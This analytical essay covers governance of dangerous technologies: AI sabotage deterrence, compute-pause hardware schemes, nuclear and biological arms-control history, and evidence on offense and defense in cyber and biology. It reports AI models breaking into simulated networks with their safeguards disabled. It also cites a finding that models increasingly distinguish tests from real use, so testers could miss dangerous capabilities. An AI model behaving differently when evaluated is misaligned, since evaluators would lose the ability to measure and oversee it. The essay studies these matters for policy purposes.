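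That would be hard for saboteurs to achieve. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. Developers can also restart training from a saved copy. In the exercises that MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. A few games among invited players are weak evidence, but like Stuxnet, they suggest that sabotage has limited effects. Making the penalty large enough might mean threatening things other than AI projects, which brings back the danger of general war.

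Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not stop every project to be useful. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows it down, and it may choose less risky methods. They don't believe a state would press on at any cost once it expected a robust response. But delay achieves less than deterrence, and it helps mainly if governments use the time to agree on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a path to such an agreement, because the threat of sabotage gives reluctant states a reason to accept inspectors.

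Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power, a 60 percent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but even on his fairly sympathetic reading, at least one step would probably fail.

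### Vulnerability or resilience

MAIM's critics disagree with it most deeply about what kept the nuclear peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could disarm the other. MAIM instead makes constant readiness to strike first the source of safety. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create fear and temptations to strike even without MAIM. They are probably right about the race, but a public doctrine of early attack could still make it worse.

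Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They would also watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and protect their computers and essential services well enough to withstand an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

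These remedies conflict with MAIM in practice. MAIM works best if data centers stay exposed, and Delaney suggests that its supporters should build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if projects became very hard to sabotage by means other than missile strikes, only the threat of those strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

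Mazarr can accept well-protected projects because he expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is wrong and a small lead can suddenly become a huge one, a government should fear a rival's well-protected project.

### A lead that keeps growing

Buterin raised this worry himself on 80,000 Hours, asking whether the competitors would stay "within sight of each other in the race". If they all grew exponentially at the same rate, a 10 percent lead would stay at 10 percent. The danger arises if growth rates rise with capability, because the leader would then pull further ahead, and a worked example shows how late the warning would come.

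Let *x* be an actor's capability, and suppose that its growth rate is *x* itself, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*².

An actor who starts at *x*₀ reaches

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*).

| Time | Follower, starting at 1.0 | Leader, starting at 1.1 | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
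| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

For more than half of this period the race looks close. Then the leader pulls away without cheating or attacking anyone. A balance among several powers could therefore look stable until shortly before it collapsed, and a rival that waited for clear evidence might act too late.

No real technology follows this equation for long, because it gives the leader infinite capability at about *t* = 0.91. Shortages of chips, energy or good ideas would eventually slow the leader, and the follower could then catch up. The danger is that the leader uses its temporary advantage to stop the follower before that happens.

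### What diffusion changes

Followers also learn from leaders, by reading their papers, hiring their staff or stealing their files. One can add this to the model by letting the follower, whose capability is *y*, close part of the gap continuously:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² + *k*(*x* − *y*).

Here *k* measures how fast technology spreads. With *k* = 1, the leader is about 4.4 times as capable as the follower at *t* = 0.9, instead of 11 times. With *k* = 5, the lead first shrinks to about 1 percent, but by *t* = 0.9 it is nearly 10 percent again and growing fast. The ratio of their capabilities falls only while *k* is larger than *y*, the growth rate the follower would have on its own. Diffusion at a fixed speed therefore postpones the break, and it would have to accelerate along with the technology to prevent it.

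The American nuclear monopoly lasted only about four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. A four-year lead in AI could be decisive if capability were multiplying several times a year. Theft might end such a lead much sooner, because a spy who copies a finished model gets most of its value at once. Delaney thinks theft could keep China close behind, but he notes that a country with fewer chips could still lag even with the same model.

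If the technology spreads widely enough to keep rival governments level, it may also reach people whom no threat deters. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that a balance based on sabotage largely requires an awkward middle level of security, with laboratories keeping their models away from terrorists and criminals but leaving them open enough for foreign governments to inspect and disrupt. Barnett and Scher leave open whether laboratories will have that level of security.

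## The case for central control of only the most dangerous technologies

Someone who can't be deterred still needs a weapon, and some weapons require materials or machines that very few people can make. A partitioned architecture takes advantage of this by centralizing control only over technologies that would let a small group do ruinous harm despite the available defenses.

The main advantage of controlling only the most dangerous technologies is that it would be far cheaper than monitoring everyone and would restrict liberty far less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly $200 million a year inspecting nuclear plants in most of the world. At the price Bostrom supposes, universal monitoring would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, several thousand times as much. An authority confined to uranium plants would also have much less power to abuse if it turned tyrannical.

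### How both camps approach it

Bostrom would aim his first, partial measures at the fields where a black ball seems most likely to appear. For biotechnology, he proposes better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and background checks for people who do certain kinds of experiments. He would also have funding bodies ask whether a finding could reduce the skill a bioterrorist needs.

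Such measures are most useful when a technique is new. A dangerous technique may at first require special equipment and expert training, so that only people in one type of laboratory can use it. Screening those people could reduce the risk considerably for a few years and give governments time to prepare for when the technique becomes easy.

Buterin starts from the opposite preference, wanting as little central control as possible. But his fallback if liability proves too weak is also a central control, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. In *d/acc* he writes that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

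Buterin chose hardware because other dividing lines have gone out of date quickly. SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent $6 million to train a model about as good as the best then available, and other developers began shifting spending from training their models to running them. He expects a limit on total computing power to last longer, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology.

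Barnett and Scher want a similar capability, which they call an "Off Switch", to give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They would use it for much longer than Buterin would, perhaps for decades. They are also pessimistic about his wider program, because they think biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. Their support for a similar control over AI despite this pessimism suggests that the case for it does not depend on accepting d/acc.

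### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin's preferred way to build this capability works as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted security chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware. Laptops and other consumer devices do not get one.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each issue a digital signature once a week.
3. The security chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
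4. Each signature is valid for every device, so nobody can authorize one data center without authorizing all the others.
5. To start a pause, the bodies stop signing, and industrial AI hardware everywhere shuts down within about a week.

Buterin considers the all-or-nothing rule a major advantage because governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and militaries worry him most. Governments could gradually add such exemptions to a law that ordered data centers to close, but this design leaves no practical way to grant one. Inspectors could check machines at random for the security chips. He also expects people to strongly resist extending the scheme to consumer devices, because connecting them to the internet every week would be a nuisance.

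The scheme treats all countries alike. Buterin contrasts it with export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side, and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits. He thinks that proposal could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization.

Requiring all three signatures makes it hard to evade a pause, because a developer would have to corrupt all three bodies. It also makes accidental pauses likely. If each body independently had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week, through error or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one accidental pause in a year would be about 79 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶). At 0.1 percent, it would be about 14 percent. The bodies would have to be extremely reliable, or the chips would need a grace period, which would also delay a real pause.

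Timing is a more serious problem, since hardware already in use has no such chip. Suppose the world's industrial AI computing power doubles every year, all new hardware has the chip, and owners keep their old machines running. The share of computing power without the chip falls to half after one year, but takes 3.3 years to reach 10 percent and 6.6 years to reach 1 percent. Governments would therefore have to begin years before the emergency. If laptops catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years, as Buterin expects, the scheme could start to weaken around the time it became fully effective.

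### The plan of 1946

Governments came closest to a full partition just after the Second World War. Dean Acheson of the US State Department led a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants. The two groups published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946.

The consultants first considered a simpler arrangement, in which countries would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs, and admit inspectors. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) explains why they rejected it. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve many of the same processes, so inspectors would have to watch every stage and guess at the intentions behind it. This would take many highly trained foreigners, whose presence would cause friction. Each country would also fear that others were cheating,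 which would give it a reason to cheat too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous activities itself. A country that operated its own uranium mine would then be in violation, and nobody would need to prove what it meant to do with the uranium. Other governments would learn of the violation at the first stage of production, while they still had time to respond.

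The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped someone obtain the raw materials, turn them into enough fissionable material of the right quality, or make that material into a weapon.

| Under the international authority | Open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
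| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Power reactors with "denatured" fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Nearly all other research |

Denatured fuel was uranium or plutonium with something added to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country seizing the denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. The activities in the right-hand column would not be wholly free, since *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* provided for licenses and for help from the authority with design.

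They could have put all of atomic energy under the authority, but thought such a monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support. Free work outside the authority would also keep its experts in touch with other scientists and counteract what they called "bureaucratic inbreeding". The international authority would still control about half of all nuclear power, because for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, a dangerous plant would have to generate about one more while making the fuel.

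*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said of its dividing line that "it will not stay fixed," and that an agency unable to keep re-examining the line would deserve no confidence. Partly for this reason, it proposed that the authority develop nuclear technology as well as police it. It argued that without such work, the authority's staff would lack the knowledge to recognize new dangers.

Two of their technical assumptions did not hold up well. In 1972 Wu found that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice. Prospectors had discovered uranium in places where no one had expected it in 1946, which would have made a monopoly of the mines harder to enforce.

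### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Mining interests had objected to international ownership, so he asked for "dominion" over uranium deposits, a vaguer term that allowed several kinds of control. He also added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, the earlier report had deliberately avoided the subjects of penalties and the veto.

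Under Baruch's plan, once the international authority was in place, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of supervision. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could detect a Soviet one.

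Gromyko also rejected international ownership as interference in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet government would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but its proposals contained almost nothing about finding secret ones. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *international control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Talks continued until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

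Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. His foreign minister, Molotov, publicly called the plan an attempt to preserve the American monopoly. Stalin did approve a proposal for special inspection bodies in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. But forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin believed Truman would not give up his. This is one participant's memory, but it fits the timing of the Soviet program.

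The consultants had worked out, at least on paper, how to tell a violation from an innocent activity. But they had no way to make a country join if joining meant giving up a weapon it expected to have soon.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved instead

In 1968 governments agreed on a more modest arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully.

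Countries own their nuclear plants and inspectors check them, which is close to the arrangement the consultants rejected in 1946. It works as well as it does largely because fissile material can be measured. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the containers and look for losses on the scale of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough to make a bomb.

The treaty also leaves enrichment under national control, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Enriching uranium to 5 percent of the isotope U-235, a typical level for power reactors, takes about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. A country can therefore come fairly close to a bomb while obeying the treaty, then expel the inspectors and finish quickly.

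In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Bostrom counted nine in 2019. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, though only in countries that accept them.

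The treaty is not the only reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Some felt safe enough under American protection, and others decided a bomb was not worth the expense. Still, an incomplete partition has coincided with a much slower spread of nuclear weapons than well-informed people expected, and it did not require a world government.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers, but it has no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992. Negotiators spent several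 years on a system of inspections, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

Inspectors would probably have had some chance of discovering a program as large as the Soviet one. A small program would be harder to discover, because accounting for material works for plutonium but not for germs. Plutonium does not reproduce, so removing a kilogram leaves a lasting shortfall in the inventory. A single bacterium that divides every hour can become a trillion in 40 hours, so an inspector could account for almost every vial in a laboratory and still learn little about what its staff could produce. Staff can also use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

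### Conditions for a partition to work

These cases suggest four conditions for central control. The first is a bottleneck, something every attacker must obtain and few suppliers can provide. Fissile material is a bottleneck, but the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's easy nukes would not be.

Other countries must also be able to detect the dangerous activity. Enrichment plants are hard to hide because they need special equipment and many skilled workers. Barnett and Scher think other countries can probably detect the most advanced AI training today, since it takes many thousands of specialized chips, but they warn that this could change.

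A third condition is a reasonably stable line between dangerous and safe uses. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) doubt that AI meets it. Proposals to test and certify AI systems the way regulators certify nuclear plants assume that someone can specify and contain the risks in advance, which is difficult when systems adapt and interact with one another. The objection is weaker against a limit on computing power, because regulators can apply one without predicting what a particular model will do. Such a limit still depends on computing power remaining a good guide to danger.

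Finally, nearly every country that could supply the bottleneck has to take part. The United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that nobody coordinates such rules worldwide, so a malicious buyer can look for a country with lax rules. Suppose that each supplier of synthetic DNA independently catches 95 percent of malicious orders. A buyer then has a 14 percent chance of getting an order through by trying up to three suppliers, and a 64 percent chance by trying up to twenty. Suppliers could remove much of this added risk by telling one another about the orders they refuse.

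| | Bottleneck | Visibility | Line between dangerous and safe | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fissile material** | Strong. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. | Good for declared plants, weaker for secret ones | Usable but narrow, because the same centrifuges serve both purposes | Nearly universal, with a few important exceptions |
| **DNA synthesis** | Weak to moderate. Many companies sell DNA, and laboratories can buy their own machines. | Good for orders from companies, poor for privately owned machines | Unstable, because scientists keep learning which sequences are dangerous | Patchy. Rules differ between countries. |
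| **Large-scale computing** | Strong for now. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. | Good while training needs huge data centers | Likely to move as smaller computers become able to do the same work | No global agreement, but a few chip-making countries could do much of the work |
| **Software exploits** | Almost none. Attackers need skill and an ordinary computer. | Poor | Very weak, because defenders look for the same flaws | Hardly possible, since anyone can take part from anywhere |

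A strong supply bottleneck can partly make up for countries not joining an agreement. A country outside an agreement on AI chips is much less of a threat if it cannot make such chips and no member will sell them to it. Governments can also create a bottleneck where none exists. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies would do this, but it would have to take effect before private synthesis machines were common and good enough to replace those companies.

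### Limits on who may use AI for hacking

Software exploits fit the conditions worst, but the AI models that are best at finding them are easier to control for a while. Few companies can build such a model, and customers use it through the company's computers, so the company can refuse requests or close accounts. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full hacking capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

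This is partition by private companies, with no central authority. Each developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous and whom to trust with them, and a competitor can decide differently. Control also ends when someone releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that openly released models catch up on cyber tasks in four to seven months.

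That is enough time to help if the trusted users repair software. If they could find and fix 20 percent of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, they would fix about 59 percent in four months and 79 percent in seven. Many hospitals and power companies take longer than that to install a repair once it exists, so their systems could still be exposed when the open model is released.

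## What present evidence shows about the balance in cyberspace and biology

Whether a few months' head start is enough for defenders depends on how capable attackers already are and how quickly defenders can respond. Researchers have measured both to some extent in cyberspace. The evidence in biology is much thinner, partly because nobody can ethically test a real attack.

Most of the evidence so far measures only what attackers can do. This differs from how much harm occurs, because a capable attacker may not want to attack or may fail against watchful defenders. Neither capability nor harm shows whether attackers or defenders would gain more from an additional dollar of spending. To measure that, researchers would have to raise both sides' budgets on the same target and see whether attacks then succeed more or less often.

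### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

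This range is an easier target than many real networks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a much harder test, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The simulated company has stronger security controls, and the test's designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Two OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run.

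| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

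The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results are impressive, but the sample is small, since a model that failed one run in five would still win all 12 about 7 percent of the time.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for the newer model, but this may refer to a single fast run.

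Several conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI calls the results a floor, because a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

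Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The test also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh's caution is right, though he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

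Models have been less successful in tests on real products. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

### How fast the attacking side improves

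AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

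AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Without this limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a task length. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Still, leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the finding of rapid growth looks solid, though the exact rate looks uncertain.

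Attackers can also get further with the same model by spending more on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt, with no observed plateau. This is the closest thing to a measurement of what attackers gain from extra investment, but the simulated networks had no defenders who could spend more in response.

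### How much harm has occurred

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's "AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had". It had to help with 337 of them and judged 80 to be nationally significant. Among large organizations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

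AI-assisted attacks seem to have increased sharply since then. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase in reports could come from victims paying more attention to AI or investigators getting better at recognizing it.

In late November an attack disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that no completed forensic investigation had established this. Regular benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, though it was still investigating.

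The NCSC said the wider series of recent attacks exploited old weaknesses and required no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. Their speed, persistence and low cost were new. The known harm is therefore serious for the victims but far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

The absence of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about AI models' capability, because companies restrict and monitor their models, criminals need time to build a working operation around a new tool, and those who could cause a catastrophe may not want one. Skeptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview had pointed to this absence, noting that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos Preview on many tests.

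### How defenders use the same tools

Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and it was fixed before the affected version reached users. AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and every model found some worth fixing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. They recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the newest AI models had done a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks.

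Spending may explain much of this surge. Anthropic's program for these organizations included up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI sees clearer progress in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that skill, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

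Exploitation helps defenders as well as attackers. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so engineers waste less time on false alarms.

The code library curl is among the most closely checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. There may have been few flaws left to find, which would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that heavy investment eventually favors the defender. But a weak search would also have found little, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

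The number of repaired flaws does not show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Defenders could repair three times as many flaws as last year and still fall behind if attackers find and exploit the remaining flaws faster.

### Why slow organizations can lose from better tools

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish "leading-edge" organizations such as Google, which can adopt new defenses quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones with old software and few security staff. They think the second group is large, citing a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

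Neglect of this kind has often done little harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the expected loot exceeds the cost. Suppose two firms each have $10,000 worth stealing, and an attack succeeds 20 percent of the time against the careless firm and 1 percent of the time against the careful one. The attacker can expect $2,000 from the first and $100 from the second. If an attack takes $5,000 of human labor, neither firm is worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $200, only the careless firm becomes worth attacking.

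Once a software company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack customers who have not installed it. Murphy and Stone cite research which found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, so a firm that takes two weeks to update would usually have been safe. If AI shortens that work to one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days, while one that updates within hours is still safe. A tool that helps Google find and repair more flaws could therefore leave a slow customer worse off.

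The NCSC now advises organizations to identify and deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Many will find that difficult. Lohn lists bureaucracy and the need to keep systems running reliably as handicaps for defenders. A hospital, for example, can't casually restart a computer that monitors patients. Companies also have too little reason to try. Murphy and Stone note that a company is rarely liable for what a breach costs its customers, and that firms tend to increase security spending only after an attack.

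Slow organizations may also have less time before powerful tools spread, because openly released models now catch up in less than the 6 to 10 months AISI found in 2025. AISI warns that this shorter lag does not predict how soon such models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview.

The same advance can favor defense at Google and attack at a small hospital, so an average over the two would describe neither. Nobody has measured which side gains more from an extra dollar, even for one kind of organization. AISI plans to add real-time defenders to its cyber ranges, which could provide a first measurement if AISI also varied how much each side may spend.

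### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

The best experimental evidence on biology is a randomized trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices do laboratory work. Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) of those who had only the internet.

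The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, and more than nine in ten failed with or without it. Practical skill seems to have been a barrier. But with only nine successes in total, the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one-fifth to nearly three times the comparison group's success rate, so the trial could easily have missed a large benefit.

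The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial has used 2026 models. Because the participants were novices, the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills but may lack a particular piece of knowledge. It measured part of what attackers might be able to do, but not how far a pathogen would spread or how well anyone could stop it.

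The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because failing to find a benefit does not rule one out. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. These findings justify caution about attackers, but they do not establish that attack has the advantage in biology.

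### Detection, clean air and vaccines

Evidence on biological defense comes mostly from natural diseases. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage over several months and offered extra vaccine doses to children there, although doctors had found no cases of paralysis. Sewage monitoring can therefore reveal a virus before hospitals do. But the officials knew which virus to look for, and an engineered pathogen that nobody has seen before is much harder to recognize.

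The results for air cleaning are mixed. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35 percent of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5 percent of those that breathed air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tried ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes and found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, possibly because residents caught infections in rooms without lamps or from people close to them. Neither study tested the layered defense that Buterin proposes.

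Designing a vaccine is now fast, but proving that it works and producing it take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, only in December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would still grow about a millionfold in that time, so other measures would have to slow it until a vaccine was ready.

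These results show that some defenses work, but not whether a dollar spent on them achieves more than a dollar spent on making a pathogen harder to stop.

### When both sides have the best possible technology

Today's tests use unfinished attack tools against unfinished defenses, so they cannot show which side will have the advantage once both mature. The models in AISI's tests broke into networks built from ordinary software, which contains many mistakes. Developers may eventually be able to prove mathematically that important programs do what their specifications require. Murphy and Stone think some well-equipped companies might come close to this with AI's help. If so, even a far more capable attacker could find nothing to exploit in the proven code, though it might still succeed by bribing an employee or using a weakness that the specification did not cover.

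In biology, the final balance depends on how dangerous a pathogen can be and how well the best possible technology could protect a human body from it. An experiment with novices is not evidence about either limit, and protection against known diseases is only a rough guide to protection against the worst pathogens that physics allows.

Extrapolating the present trend would not show whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage later. AISI's doubling times describe only the attacking side, and even a reliable measurement of which side gains more today could be misleading, because the advantage can shift from one side to the other as both invest more.

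## Whether technologies can be governed separately

The balance between offense and defense may differ from field to field. AI could help developers remove nearly all the flaws from important software while engineered pathogens stayed as hard to stop as ever. A partitioned architecture would therefore govern each field according to its own balance, but this works only if the fields are separate in practice. Attackers may combine technologies from several fields, and officials may be unable to control one field without controlling the rest.

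### When strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Buterin about an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai expected AI to speed up research of every kind, and argued that any one line of research that favored attackers could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin replied that one offense-dominant domain is not a failure in itself, because defense-dominant domains can compensate for it. He gave the example of cannons, which made castles useless, but thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

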